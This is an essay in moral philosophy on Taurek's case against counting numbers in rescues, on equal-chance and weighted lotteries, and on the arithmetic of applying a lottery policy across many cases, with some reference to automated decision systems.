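# Lotteries in single rescue cases and allocation policies applied across millions of AI decisions

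## One rescue, two groups: Taurek's case and the terms of the question

Moral philosophers use rescue cases to study how to choose whom to help when nobody can help everyone. In the simplest case, a rescuer can save only one of two groups of strangers, and the groups differ only in size. Most people think the rescuer should save the larger group. Some philosophers deny this, and a few hold that the rescuer should toss a coin so that everyone has the same chance of living.

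The debate developed around single emergencies, such as a doctor with one supply of a drug or a lifeguard with one boat. Hospitals, ambulance services and AI developers instead choose a rule and apply it repeatedly, and an AI system may apply the same rule in millions of cases. A coin toss that looks fair, or at least harmless, in one emergency might look different as a standing rule.

The best-known case in this debate comes from John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), and he took it from Philippa Foot. Someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will certainly die without it. One of them needs the whole supply and the other five need a fifth each, so the owner can save either the one or the five. The six are *claimants*, meaning people who could be rescued and will die if they are not.

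Taurek deliberately keeps the case simple so that only the numbers differ. He leaves aside the option of helping nobody and choices in which the two groups share members. The person who needs the whole dose is not about to discover a wonder drug, and none of the six has a contract with the owner.

People who would save the five usually reason that five deaths are worse than one, and that an owner who can prevent either should prevent the worse. Taurek rejects this reasoning and holds that the owner has no duty to save the five. Derek Parfit (1978) replied a year later in *Innumerate Ethics*, asking whether the fact that we would be helping more people is a reason to help the many. *Numbers scepticism* is the view that the number of people in a group is not in itself a reason to save that group. A numbers sceptic might give the drug to the five because they had paid for it in advance, but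 not because there are five of them.

### Why losses might not add up

*Aggregation* means adding up the losses or claims of different people and choosing based on the total. An owner who gives the drug to the five, reasoning that five deaths outweigh one, is aggregating. Hardly anyone objects to adding up losses within a single life, such as counting ten days of pain as worse for a person than one.

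Taurek attacks the judgement that five deaths are worse than one by imagining that the drug belongs to David, the one person who needs all of it. Suppose someone urges David to give it up because the deaths of five people would be far worse than his own. David might well ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, just as each of the five would find their own death worse. These judgements are all acceptable because each is about how things stand for somebody. Taurek's objection is to the further claim that the five deaths are worse in themselves, and not just worse for someone. Anyone who accepts that claim has to admit that people should prefer the outcome in which the five live, which would make David's preference for his own survival a moral failing. Taurek holds that David shows no such failing, and so rejects the impersonal judgement.

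A defender of aggregation can answer that David's position is special because people are permitted to favour their own survival. David could do so and still grant that five deaths are worse than one from the standpoint of a stranger with no stake. Taurek rejects this distinction between David and the stranger, and he gives a separate argument for doing so, about rescuers who favour a friend.

He also contrasts people with valued objects. If fire threatened six objects of equal value, five in one room and one in another, he would fetch the five because together they are worth five times as much to him. The loss of an arm of Michelangelo's *Pietà* means something to him even though the statue will not miss it, but the loss of a person's arm matters to him because that person will miss it. In a rescue, he cares about "the loss to the individual" rather than the loss *of* the individual.

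Each of the five stands to lose only one life, and that loss is no greater for any of them if four others, or forty-nine others, die too. Similarly, Taurek argues, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

This is hard to dispute as a description, since people who aggregate do not suppose that anyone suffers the total. The disputed step is the inference from "nobody suffers the sum" to "the sum has no weight", which needs the premise that only a loss suffered by a single person can give a rescuer a reason. That premise looks more plausible in the headache case than in the drug case, because a migraine is worse than any of the headaches set against it, whereas David's death is no worse than the death of any of the five. Someone could refuse to let any number of headaches outweigh a migraine and still weigh the number of deaths on each side.

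An *anti-aggregative view* accepts the disputed step. On this view, only comparisons between one person's loss or claim and another's can justify a choice. David's death is compared with each of the five deaths separately, never with all five together, and every comparison is a tie.

### Must the rescuer toss a coin?

If every comparison is level, the owner still has to decide who gets the drug. An *equal-chance lottery* gives every claimant the same chance of rescue. For example, if the owner tosses a fair coin between the five and the one, each of the six has a one-half chance of getting the drug. Taurek asks, "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?", and goes on, "Perhaps I could flip a coin." He writes that this option, where it is available, "would seem to best express my equal concern and respect for each person". He later says he is "inclined" to give equal chances, and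 he would toss the coin even between fifty people and one.

Those sentences could express two different views. On one, the rescuer *must* hold the lottery, so an owner who simply gives the drug to the five does wrong. On the other, the rescuer *may* save either group, and the coin is just one decent way to choose.

Many philosophers, among them Michael Otsuka and Ben Bradley, have attributed the requirement to Taurek. Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, thinks they misread him. On Doggett's account, Taurek's 1977 arguments all conclude that the rescuer may save either group, and deriving a duty to hand out chances requires premises that Taurek never states. Doggett also points out that Taurek asks what one *should* do but answers with what he *would* do, and that he distinguishes the two elsewhere in the article. A coin flip does stop the rescuer from picking the richest or the cleverest,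 but so does a children's counting rhyme, which gives nobody an equal chance. Taurek told Frances Kamm, another philosopher who works on these cases, that the problem first occurred to him when he had to deal with a conflict among his own children.

Doggett lists Gerald Lang and Rob Lawlor among those who misread Taurek, because of a 2013 article. By 2016, in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, Lang and Lawlor were also criticising what they call the standard interpretation. They hold that equal chances are all-important to Taurek, but that he argues for something weaker than a principle requiring them. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, T. M. Scanlon (2025) groups Taurek both with Elizabeth Anscombe, who thinks neither choice wrongs anyone, and with those who think one should flip a coin, which Scanlon thinks Taurek also suggested.

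Doggett has the better case on the wording, though two passages count against his reading. Taurek uses the word "thus" to move from having no reason to prefer either group to giving each person an equal chance. He also closes the article by doubting that people who send a rescue ship to the larger group first can be showing equal concern for everyone, which sounds like more than a report of personal inclination.

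The difference matters when the choice is repeated. If the rescuer may save either group, a hospital can give the drug to the larger group every time without wronging anyone, but if the rescuer must hold a lottery, the hospital must hold one every time, whatever the consequences. An objection based on the consequences of repeated lotteries is therefore strongest against the view that they are obligatory, whether or not Taurek held it.

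### One person's reasons, before and after the toss

A fuller argument for an obligatory lottery comes from contractualism, the moral theory that Scanlon set out in the 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. On this theory, an act is wrong when any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the only reasons relevant to whether a principle can be rejected are "various individuals' reasons for objecting to that principle and alternatives to it". People can object only on their own behalf, not on behalf of a group. A swimmer whom a lifeguard leaves to drown can object to drowning, but cannot strengthen the objection by pointing out that four other people drowned too, because their deaths did not happen to that swimmer.

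Five swimmers are on one rock and one is on another. The tide is coming in, and the lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Each of the five objects to a principle that permits saving the one, and the lone swimmer objects just as strongly to any principle that permits saving the five. A coin toss seems to resolve the conflict because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no other principle guarantees everyone at least an even chance. If the five have a chance *p* of rescue and the lifeguard always goes to one rock or the other, the lone swimmer's chance is 1 − *p*. The smaller of these two chances is highest when *p* is one half, so anyone who objects to having only an even chance is asking for a rule that gives someone else a smaller one.

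Measuring complaints by chances, as this argument does, is a choice. A rule can be judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, or *ex post*, by what people actually suffer or gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city with cars until a driver who is not at fault kills him while he is walking his dog. Ex ante, a rule that permits driving exposed Bob to a tiny risk in return for large benefits, but ex post, it led to his death.

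Ex ante, the coin gives all six swimmers an even chance of rescue. Ex post, some of them live and the others die, just as they would have after a direct choice.

Scanlon now thinks his earlier treatment of aggregation was mistaken. He still holds that a reason for rejecting a principle must be some one person's own, but he no longer assumes that this person needs to consider only the strongest opposing reason. Once all the opposing reasons count, he argues, the lifeguard must save the larger group. He also attributes much of the appeal of coin tossing, at least within contractualism, to the assumption he has dropped. A strictly anti-aggregative view therefore has to require both that reasons belong to single persons and that each person's reason be compared with only one other person's at a time.

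Even the strict view differs from numbers scepticism, because someone who refuses to add up losses may have another reason to save the five. Kamm and Scanlon have both offered tie-breaking arguments, which try to establish a duty to save the larger group without adding one person's loss to another's.

### A case and a policy

Policies might offer one such route. A doctor with one supply of the drug and six patients on the ward decides a single case, whereas a hospital that writes an instruction for every future shortage adopts a policy, possibly before anyone knows which patients it will affect. In an example from Kamm, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a city considers whether to let its ambulances speed when speeding saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. The city would be adopting a policy if it allowed this, while a driver with five patients in the back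 and a pedestrian in the road would be deciding a single case.

Contractualists blur this distinction a little, since they judge every act by a general principle. But a principle that covers a kind of case might be applied only once. The hospital's instruction will govern many cases, and the people who write it can consider in advance how those cases are likely to turn out as a whole.

Two policies matter most for rescues. Under a *lottery policy*, the rescuer holds a separate equal-chance lottery in every case, with a new coin toss for each shortage of the drug. Under a *counting policy*, the rescuer saves the larger group in every case, so the five always get the drug, and tosses a coin only when the groups are equal. The *shortfall* of any other policy is the number of lives the counting policy saves minus the number that policy saves. If there is one shortage and the coin favours the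 one, the lottery policy's shortfall is four. A *standing minority* is a group of people who can tell in advance that they will usually be in the smaller group, as the few residents at one end of an island might.

Do repeated lotteries predictably lead to more deaths than always saving the larger group? A single toss cannot show this, because the coin may select the five, and then the same number of people survive under either method. If repeated lotteries do, someone who denies that losses add up across people has to say whether the additional deaths count against the lotteries, given that no one person bears the combined loss.

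The other question is whether someone who rejects aggregation must still count numbers when choosing a policy. Taurek allowed that they might, in a passage about a coastguard captain who follows a rule that everyone could have accepted beforehand. If he was right, a numbers sceptic could consistently toss a coin over one supply of the drug and program a machine to save the larger group every time.

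## What a million lotteries cost in lives

When the owner of the drug tosses a coin between five people and one, the toss leads to either four extra deaths or none, compared with giving the drug to the five, and nobody knows beforehand which. Someone who tosses a coin in each of a million such shortages can predict the total number of extra deaths to within a fraction of a percent.

Suppose that the smaller group has *n* people and the larger group has *m*, and that the rescuer holds a lottery which the smaller group wins with probability *p*. The rescuer saves *n* people with probability *p* and *m* people with probability 1 − *p*. On average, the number of survivors is

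*pn* + (1 − *p*)*m* = *m* − *p*(*m* − *n*).

The counting policy saves *m*, so the expected shortfall in each case is

*p*(*m* − *n*).

The expected loss of life from a lottery, meaning the average over many repetitions, is the chance that the smaller group wins multiplied by the number of additional people who die when it does. A fair coin toss between one person and five gives ½ × 4, or two lives.

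The shortfall in lives saved depends on the difference in size between the groups, not their ratio. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, compares a choice between one person and two with a choice between 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001. In both, tossing a coin saves half a life fewer on average than saving the larger group. Lawlor thinks the toss is easier to defend in the second choice, because the same possible loss of one life gives a million people a chance of survival instead of one.

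A fair coin toss between two groups saves, on average, half of the people at risk, however they are divided. In *The New Taurek Problem*, Hirose imagines a sinking ship with a crew of six and two lifeboats that hold up to five each. The rescuers can reach only one boat, but they can tell the crew by radio how to divide themselves. If the rescuers then toss a coin between the boats, they save three people on average whether the crew splits one and five, two and four, or three and three. The coin toss saves fewer people on average than the counting policy only when the groups are unequal. The counting policy saves five people from the first split, four from the second and three from the third, so the average shortfall is two lives, one life and none, respectively.

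### A million cases of one against five

Suppose there are a million separate drug shortages, and in each the supply can save either one person or five others. The counting policy saves 5,000,000 of the six million claimants. Coin tosses save 3,000,000 on average, which is 2,000,000 fewer.

That figure is a net loss of life. The single person wins the coin toss in about 500,000 cases. In those cases, 2,500,000 people die who would have been saved under the counting policy, and 500,000 people live who would have been left to die under it.

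Some philosophers want to give the smaller group less than an even chance of rescue, but still some chance. *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (2020) defines a proportionally weighted lottery as one in which each group's chance of rescue is proportional to its size. Saunders supports the idea in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases* (2009). For one against five, Lawlor suggests rolling a die and saving the single person only on a 1.

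Jens Timmermann reaches the same odds by a different method, which Bradley (2009) describes in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*. Timmermann would spin a wheel of fortune with one sector for each claimant and go to the person it selects. Once there, the rescuer has a duty to save anyone else in the same place. Five of the six sectors therefore lead to the larger group, although the wheel selects only individuals.

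When *p* is one sixth, an average of 26/6 people survive per case. Over a million cases, the weighted lottery saves about 4,333,000 people. This is about 667,000 fewer than always saving the larger group would save, and a third of the coin flip's shortfall.

A hospital might instead guarantee every smaller group a 10% chance, whatever the groups' sizes. The shortfall is then 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 lives per case, or 400,000 lives over the million cases.

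The 10% guarantee loses fewer lives than the weighted lottery here, but not always. For one person against *m*, the weighted lottery's expected shortfall is (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) lives, which stays below one however large *m* becomes, because the single person's chance shrinks as the other group grows. If that chance is fixed, the shortfall keeps rising with *m*. With one against fifty, a coin toss loses an average of 24.5 more lives than always saving the fifty, the 10% guarantee loses 4.9 more, and the weighted lottery loses just under one more.

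### Why the total hardly varies

The *standard deviation* is the usual measure of how far an actual run of tosses might stray from the average, which the average alone doesn't show. It is calculated by squaring the distance between each possible result and the average, averaging those squares according to how likely each result is, and taking the square root.

A single coin toss decides whether one person or five people are saved. Both results are two away from the average of three, so the standard deviation is two people.

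With two tosses, the average is six survivors. If the larger group wins both tosses, ten people live, which is four above the average. If the smaller group wins both, two people live, which is four below. Half the time each group wins once, and six people live. The squared distances from the average for the four equally likely sequences are 16, 0, 0 and 16. Their mean is 8, so the standard deviation is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Compared with one toss, the average number of survivors doubles but the standard deviation rises by only about 40%, because a good result in one case often offsets a bad result in the other.

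If the tosses are independent, the average squared distance between the number of survivors and its mean grows in proportion to the number of cases, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of cases. With a hundred times as many cases, the average number of survivors is a hundred times as large, but the standard deviation is only ten times as large.

| Cases of one against five | Average number of survivors | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Expected shortfall |
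|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 2 |
| 100 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 200 | 0.67% | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.067% | 2,000,000 |

This result means that the gap between the number of heads and half the number of tosses shrinks as a share of all the tosses, though people often misremember it as meaning that heads and tails will even out. The gap itself typically grows, and is about √*N*/2 for *N* tosses, according to a statistics lecture from UC Santa Cruz. In a million tosses the typical gap is 500 heads, or 2,000 lives, since each toss that goes the other way changes the number of survivors by four. The chance that exactly half the tosses favour the larger group is only about 1 in 1,250.

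A typical error of 2,000 lives is a thousandth of the 2,000,000 shortfall. About 95% of the time, the total number of survivors would fall within 4,000 of the 3,000,000 average. LibreTexts' *Discrete Random Variables* proves Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of a result at least *k* standard deviations from the average to at most 1/*k*². Missing the average by 100,000 or more would take a result at least fifty standard deviations away, so its probability is at most 1 in 2,500, and the true probability is far smaller. To do as well as the counting policy, the coin would have to favour the larger group a million times in a row, and the odds against that are a number with more than 300,000 digits.

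For other lotteries, the standard deviation in a single case is (*m* − *n*)√(*p*(1 − *p*)), and for a million independent cases it is a thousand times that. That is about 1,500 lives for the weighted lottery between one and five, and 1,200 for the 10% guarantee.

Even over a million cases, though, the total shortfall is predictable only if the result that loses more lives comes up many times. Lawlor objects to weighted lotteries by imagining one person against a million. The single person would almost certainly lose, but if that person won, the rescuer would have to let a million people die. The expected shortfall is just under one life per case, or just under a million lives over a million such cases. But the single person would win only about once in those million cases on average. There is a 37% chance that this never happens and the shortfall is zero, and about the same chance that it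 happens exactly once. The standard deviation of the total shortfall is roughly as large as its expected value.

### When most groups are equal

A million cases of one against five is an extreme example, chosen to make the sums easy. A milder mix, also invented, has 900,000 cases of one against one, 90,000 of one against two, and 10,000 of one against five.

Under the counting policy, the rescuer tosses a coin in the 900,000 equal cases and saves one person each time. The rescuer saves two people in each of the 90,000 cases and five in each of the 10,000. The total is 900,000 + 180,000 + 50,000 = 1,130,000 survivors. Tossing a coin in every case saves an average of 900,000 + 135,000 + 30,000 = 1,065,000, which is 65,000 fewer. As a check, 1,065,000 is half of the 2,130,000 claimants in the mix.

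Coin tosses save 40% fewer people than the counting policy in the first example and just under 6% fewer here. The result is still easy to predict. The equal cases add nothing to the spread, since one person survives whichever way the coin lands. The other two kinds of case together give a standard deviation of 250, about 0.4% of the shortfall.

Rare but very unequal cases account for a disproportionate share of the shortfall. The cases of one against five make up only 1% of the mix but account for 20,000 of the 65,000 lives. If they were one against fifty, they would account for 245,000 and the total shortfall would be 290,000, even with the other 99% of cases unchanged. Anyone estimating the shortfall from a lottery policy therefore needs to know how often the groups are unequal and by how much, which can't be learned from an average group size.

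The choice of lottery matters less in this mix than in the first example. Weighted lotteries would lose about 37,000 lives and the 10% guarantee 13,000, if both used a fair coin between equal groups.

Lotteries can also lead to more deaths when every choice is between two people, if one of them is more likely to benefit. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) simulated ventilator shortages using the records of 3,707 hospital admissions in the Rochester area of New York. They paired patients at random and compared a lottery with several published rules for deciding who gets a ventilator. They assumed that patients who didn't get a ventilator would die, and that those who did would live or die as the records showed.

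With one ventilator for every two patients, a rule that gave priority to younger age groups saved about 29 more lives per thousand patients than the lottery did. New York's 2015 guidelines, which rank patients by how badly their organs are failing, saved about 13 more, and a Maryland protocol saved 8.5 more.

The shortfall formula also applies to these choices if *m* and *n* are the two patients' chances of surviving with a ventilator. A coin toss between a patient with a 90% chance and one with a 60% chance saves 0.15 fewer lives on average than choosing the patient with the better chance. A thousand patients make five hundred pairs, so the gap between the age-based rule and the lottery is about 58 lives per thousand choices. For the invented mix, the gap is 65 lives per thousand choices, all of it due to the size of the groups.

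### One toss for every case

The small standard deviations above depend on a separate toss in each case. Suppose a hospital network instead tosses a single coin on its first day and uses the result for all million cases of one against five. If the coin comes up heads, the larger group gets the drug every time, and if tails, the smaller group does.

Before that toss, every claimant still has a one-half chance, and the average number of survivors is still 3,000,000. But the network will save either 5,000,000 people or 1,000,000, so the standard deviation rises from 2,000 to 2,000,000. The Cambridge lecture notes *Discrete random variables* use a similar example to show why the law of large numbers needs independence. If every toss in a series is the same toss, the share of heads stays at either zero or one however long the series continues.

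Between these extremes, the network could toss a thousand coins and use each to decide a thousand cases, which would give a standard deviation of about 63,000. Something like this could happen by accident if many copies of a program drew their "random" choices from the same list of numbers.

Dependence between cases can also make the total more certain. Under strict alternation, the network saves the larger group in one case and the smaller group in the next. If it tosses a coin to decide which group size to save first, every claimant again starts with a one-half chance. The network then saves five people in each of half a million cases and one person in each of the other half million, for a total of exactly 3,000,000.

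| Procedure for a million cases of one against five | Average number of survivors | Possible totals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate toss in each case | 3,000,000 | Almost always within 10,000 of the average | 2,000 |
| One toss for all cases | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 or 5,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Alternation, with one toss to decide who goes first | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 only | 0 |

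*Save the Five* gives a smaller example of the same effect, in which a die roll has already sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a bigger one, but nobody knows the result. A rescuer who sends the ship to the bigger island gives each person a five-in-six chance and is certain to save exactly five. If the rescuer rolled a separate die for each person, with the same five-in-six chance, an average of five would still survive, but all six would live about a third of the time and sometimes several would die.

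Alternation has practical drawbacks. After the first case, anyone who knows their place in the queue knows whether they will live, and whoever controls the queue can move a favoured patient up or down one place. When group sizes vary, the network has to alternate separately within each kind of case, or some of the spread returns.

Neither alternation nor the single toss is strictly a lottery policy, because neither holds a new lottery in each case. But if all that matters is that every claimant starts with the same chance, the three procedures are equally good. Hirose raises this problem with the lifeboats. Splitting the crew three and three guarantees three survivors, while splitting them one and five risks saving only one. Hirose thinks this certainty gives even someone committed to tossing a coin a reason to prefer the equal split. The same reasoning favours alternation over the single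 toss. According to Hirose, Taurek cannot accept this reasoning, because he rejects any impersonal standpoint from which one split could be better than another.

A related difficulty is that an objection to lotteries based on their shortfall being predictable applies to separate tosses but not to the single toss, though both have the same expected shortfall. Separate tosses are practically certain to save about two million fewer lives, while the single toss has an even chance of saving four million fewer or no fewer.

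### More deaths, and whether that is worse

Taurek could accept every figure above, since he objects to adding up different people's losses, not to counting survivors. No single person suffers the loss of two million lives when a hospital network tosses coins. Compared with the counting policy, about 2,500,000 people each lose their own life and about 500,000 others each keep theirs.

"Two million more people die" is therefore a different claim from "it is worse that two million more people die". Lawlor quotes the passage in which Taurek refuses to call the deaths of the five worse unless he can explain "to whom or for whom or relative to what purpose". If a health ministry aims to reduce deaths, Taurek can agree that the lottery policy is worse relative to that purpose, but he would deny that the ministry was obliged to have that aim.

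Lawlor finds Taurek's refusal unconvincing. In Lawlor's view, David may prefer his own survival only because expecting him to want his own death would be too demanding. But a rescuer with no tie to any of the six who still prefers that the five die seems to Lawlor morally deficient.

That argument is about one rescuer and six people, and it is no stronger or weaker across a million cases. Unless repetition adds a reason of its own, a sceptic who will not say that five deaths are worse than one has no more reason to say that three million are worse than one million.

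## Whether repetition gives a new reason to count

A critic can use the arithmetic of repeated lotteries to argue against them. The critic predicts that a lottery policy will leave more people dead than a counting policy, and judges that a policy that will predictably leave more people dead than an available alternative is worse, or at least harder to justify. The critic concludes that a hospital able to choose between the two should reject lotteries, unless something else outweighs the extra deaths.

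Over a million cases of one against five, tossing a coin would save about two million fewer lives than always saving the five, as predicted. The dispute is therefore about how to judge that shortfall.

Taurek denies the judgement for five people and for fifty. "I cannot see how or why the mere addition of numbers should change anything," he writes. His discussion of pain shows why a million cases would not change his mind either. He imagines asking a stranger to bear considerable pain to spare him a lesser one, and thinks the stranger has no reason to agree. He thinks the same if more people would each escape a lesser pain, because if none of them can give the stranger a good reason, the group can't either. A second drug shortage likewise adds six more people, none of whom has a stronger claim than anyone in the first.

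Repetition removes the hope that the coin will favour the larger group, but Taurek never relied on that hope. He thinks it permissible to give the whole dose to David if David is a friend, even knowing that five strangers will then die. Someone who accepts those five certain deaths has no special difficulty accepting deaths that are certain only in total, across many coin tosses.

On an anti-aggregative view, one of the five who loses a coin toss has no stronger complaint against the lottery than a single person who would have won it has against a policy of always saving the five. This is a reply to the critic who makes only the weaker claim that the lottery policy is harder to justify.

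### When everyone knows their place

Suppose that everyone in the million shortages already knows whether they are alone or one of five. Switching from lotteries to counting would raise the chance of rescue from 1/2 to 1 for each person in a group of five, and lower it from 1/2 to 0 for each person who is alone.

In *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, Chapman describes *pairwise comparison*, a method that compares people's losses two at a time and chooses the option that makes the largest individual loss as small as possible. Keeping the lotteries lowers the chance of rescue by 50 percentage points for each of five million people, while switching to counting lowers it by the same amount for each of one million people. The largest individual loss is the same either way, so the policies tie, as the options did in the single case. They also tie if we compare deaths instead of chances, since the most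 that anyone loses under either policy is one life.

The same is true of a weighted lottery. Switching from it to counting takes a 1/6 chance from the one person and gives 1/6 to each of the five. Each of the others always gains as much chance as the single person loses, so comparing individual gains and losses never favours one division of chances over another, and it doesn't favour the coin toss either. The contractualist argument for the coin instead compares people's final chances, and by that measure counting does worse because it leaves a million people with no chance. Neither comparison supports counting, so a strict anti-aggregationist may be undecided between the policies or prefer lotteries, depending on which comparison matters.

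Taurek calls it natural to compare individual losses in this way, but he stops short of saying that one ought always to spare the person with the largest loss. Chapman suggests that he may have been wary of where this leads. Take three possible outcomes, with numbers for how well each person fares:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| E | 8 | 4 | 3 |

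D beats C, because Harriet would lose 7 under C and nobody would lose more than 5 under D. E beats D, because Tom would lose 7 under D and nobody would lose more than 6 under E. But C beats E, because Dick would lose 6 under E and nobody would lose more than 2 under C. A hospital using this method to choose among three policies could therefore find that each was worse than one of the others. This problem is absent from the simple drug shortages only because all their comparisons are ties.

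Chapman also summarises an argument, put to Taurek by several critics, that is meant to show from such ties that numbers count. Suppose it is equally good to save Xavier or Yvonne, and equally good to save Xavier or the pair Yvonne and Zak. Saving Yvonne and Zak must then be as good as saving Yvonne alone. But saving Zak as well helps him and harms nobody, so it is better. Anyone who accepts that last step, and thinks that "equally good" carries over from one comparison to the next, must accept that saving the pair is better than saving Xavier.

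If the argument works, it also shows that one million deaths are better than three million. But it needs only three people and one occasion, so a million cases don't strengthen it. Lawlor says a similar argument by Frances Kamm ends in stalemate. Taurek can agree that a rescuer who is saving Yvonne should save Zak too, because that is better for Zak, and still deny that two deaths are worse than one from an impersonal point of view. He can also say that having no reason to prefer saving Xavier or saving the pair is different from ranking the two options equal.

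### Parfit's repeated trade-offs

A better-known argument from repetition works without adding up losses across people. In *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003), Parfit considers the claim that we ought to save one person from a year of pain rather than save any number of others from one minute of the same pain. He imagines a community of just over a million people in which each person faces the year once and the minute every other time. If the community always prevents the year, Parfit argues, everyone ends up with more pain than if it always prevented the minutes.

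Suppose there are exactly 1,000,001 people. If the community always prevents the year of pain, each person still suffers one minute on each of the million occasions when somebody else is spared. A year has 525,600 minutes, so everyone suffers for about 1.9 years. If the community always prevents the minutes instead, everyone suffers for one year. Parfit rounds a year to half a million minutes, so he describes the difference as one more year of pain. He makes the same argument about longer life, where always giving one person an extra year leaves everyone with one additional year instead of about 1.9.

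The size of the community matters as well as the repetition. With only 100,001 people, a policy of preventing the year of pain would leave each person with 100,000 minutes of pain, or about 69 days, which is much better than a year. The policy becomes worse for everyone only when each person's minutes add up to more than a year.

Even then, it doesn't immediately follow that preventing the year of pain is wrong on a single occasion. One dose of a painkiller may be harmless even though fifty in an hour would be fatal. Parfit's defenders can answer that the trade-offs, unlike the doses, don't interact. Preventing Bob's year of pain does the same good and places the same burden on others, whatever happened on Jim's turn. They can then argue that if every trade-off is alike and the series is wrong, each one is wrong. This inference assumes that if the other choices in a series don't change a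 choice's effects, they can't change whether it is wrong.

Parfit's argument about the choice between policies, though, is strong even against a strict anti-aggregationist. Each person can compare 1.9 years of their own pain with one year of it, and everyone in the community prefers the same policy.

This works because the same people are affected repeatedly. If a million and one separate communities each faced the choice once, one person in each would escape a year of pain and everyone else would suffer an extra minute. Nobody would accumulate a million minutes, so we would again be comparing one person's year with another person's minute. Those communities would also need about a trillion people, more than a hundred times the number alive. A policy that imposes tiny burdens on a million people at a time soon has to burden the same people again.

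When the same people are affected by more than one choice, there can be a reason to count even if the individual losses are equal. Suppose a nurse has enough medicine on Monday to cure either both Ann and Cy or only Bea, and on Tuesday either both Bea and Di or only Ann. All the headaches are equally bad. If the nurse picks the larger group both times, all four people have one headache cured. If the nurse picks the smaller group both times, Ann and Bea still have one headache each cured, but Cy and Di get nothing. Tossing a separate coin each day also gives Ann and Bea one cure each on average, but gives Cy and Di only an even chance of a cure. Counting helps Cy and Di without leaving Ann or Bea worse off on average, so a numbers sceptic who is choosing for both days has a reason to count.

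The million shortages don't allow this sort of rearrangement. Each of the six million people appears in only one shortage, and counting takes away the single person's only chance of survival. Having the same people return wouldn't help much, because someone who dies in one shortage can't make up the loss in a later one.

### Does a series have to match its steps?

But repetition can cause trouble even without overlap. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu defends partial aggregation, views on which losses add up only when they are close enough in seriousness to the loss on the other side. On these views, saving a million people from quadriplegia can outweigh saving one life, but curing any number of headaches cannot. Joe Horton had argued that such views give unacceptable results when someone makes many choices.

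In one of Wu's examples, a rescuer must make three choices about six islands with no inhabitants in common. The view requires the rescuer to save twenty arms rather than one life, and twenty fingers rather than one arm, but one life rather than any number of fingers.

| Day | Saved by following the view | Left unsaved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
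| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

By Wednesday evening the rescuer has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Choosing the other option each day would have saved twice as many of each. If the rescuer had faced a single choice between the two totals, the same view would have required the larger one.

A critic needs three assumptions to turn this into a contradiction. The first is that a choice within a series has the same moral status as the same choice made alone. The second is that a series is permissible if every step in it is. The third is that if a series is permissible, it is also permissible to choose its final result outright. Wu argues that these assumptions mix two ways of deciding. On the *Immediate Perspective*, a person considers only what the present choice will affect, including later options. On the *Planning Perspective*, a person considers every available sequence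 and picks one with a best final outcome. The first assumption fits the Immediate Perspective, but the third fits the Planning Perspective.

In ordinary matters, choices that seem reasonable one at a time can together produce a needless loss. Wu imagines having no settled preference between coffee and tea, even when one of them comes with a dollar. On Monday the choice is between coffee with a dollar and plain tea, and on Tuesday between tea with a dollar and plain coffee. Picking the plain drink seems reasonable each time, but anyone who does so on both days could have had one coffee and one tea anyway, plus two dollars. The nurse's two days have the same structure, with Cy and Di in place of the dollars.

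Horton objected to both perspectives. If the planning perspective is right, what a rescuer ought to do on Monday may depend on whether the rescuer will live until Wednesday. If the immediate choice is what matters, the rescuer must make three choices whose combined result would have been forbidden as a single option on Monday. Both implications seem absurd. Wu replies that each objection is convincing only to someone who already accepts the other perspective. That is fair, but a partial aggregationist must still accept one of the odd results.

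Wu suggests that the answer may depend on whether the same person is affected each time. The separateness of persons might rule out combining reasons across the islands, where each inhabitant is affected once, but allow it across the drinks, where one person bears all the effects. If so, Parfit's community should plan across its million and one turns, but a rescuer facing a million unrelated shortages should consider each separately.

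A numbers sceptic need not rely on this suggestion. Pairwise comparison produces a tie between five claims and one in a single shortage, and it also produces a tie when all million shortages are considered together. Either policy is therefore permissible on both views, and considering the shortages together reveals nothing the sceptic had missed when choosing one at a time. Partial aggregation has a problem because its verdicts change when the three choices are combined into one.

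Writing a policy is closer to the single large choice than to a series of choices. In Wu's example, snapping one's fingers next Sunday would greatly improve David Attenborough's lunch. This gives nobody a reason to do anything on Monday, unless a friend asks that day for a promise not to snap, in which case the lunch is a reason to refuse. Someone who sets a hospital's rule for future shortages is in a similar position to the person asked for the promise, and should consider everyone the rule will affect. That person can't ignore later claimants on the ground that the rule doesn't affect them yet, but this doesn't show that their claims can be added together.

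### Weighing fairness against lives

People who already count lives might expect repetition to matter more to them. Some of them also value lotteries and must balance the two. The philosopher John Broome thinks it is unfair to deny someone an equal chance, but that in a choice between saving one person and saving five, the expected loss of two lives from an equal lottery outweighs this unfairness. Lawlor also holds that numbers and chances both matter and that either can outweigh the other.

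Lang and Lawlor argue that Taurek should have reached the same position. He objects to counting because no single person suffers five deaths, but no single person enjoys the fairness of a lottery either, since fairness is a relation between different people's chances. They give the example of someone who has made one promise to each of six people and can keep either five of the promises or only the other one. It would be strange to say that the five promises have no greater weight because no one person received them all. If Taurek asks for whom it is better to save more people, they answer that it is better for the people saved.

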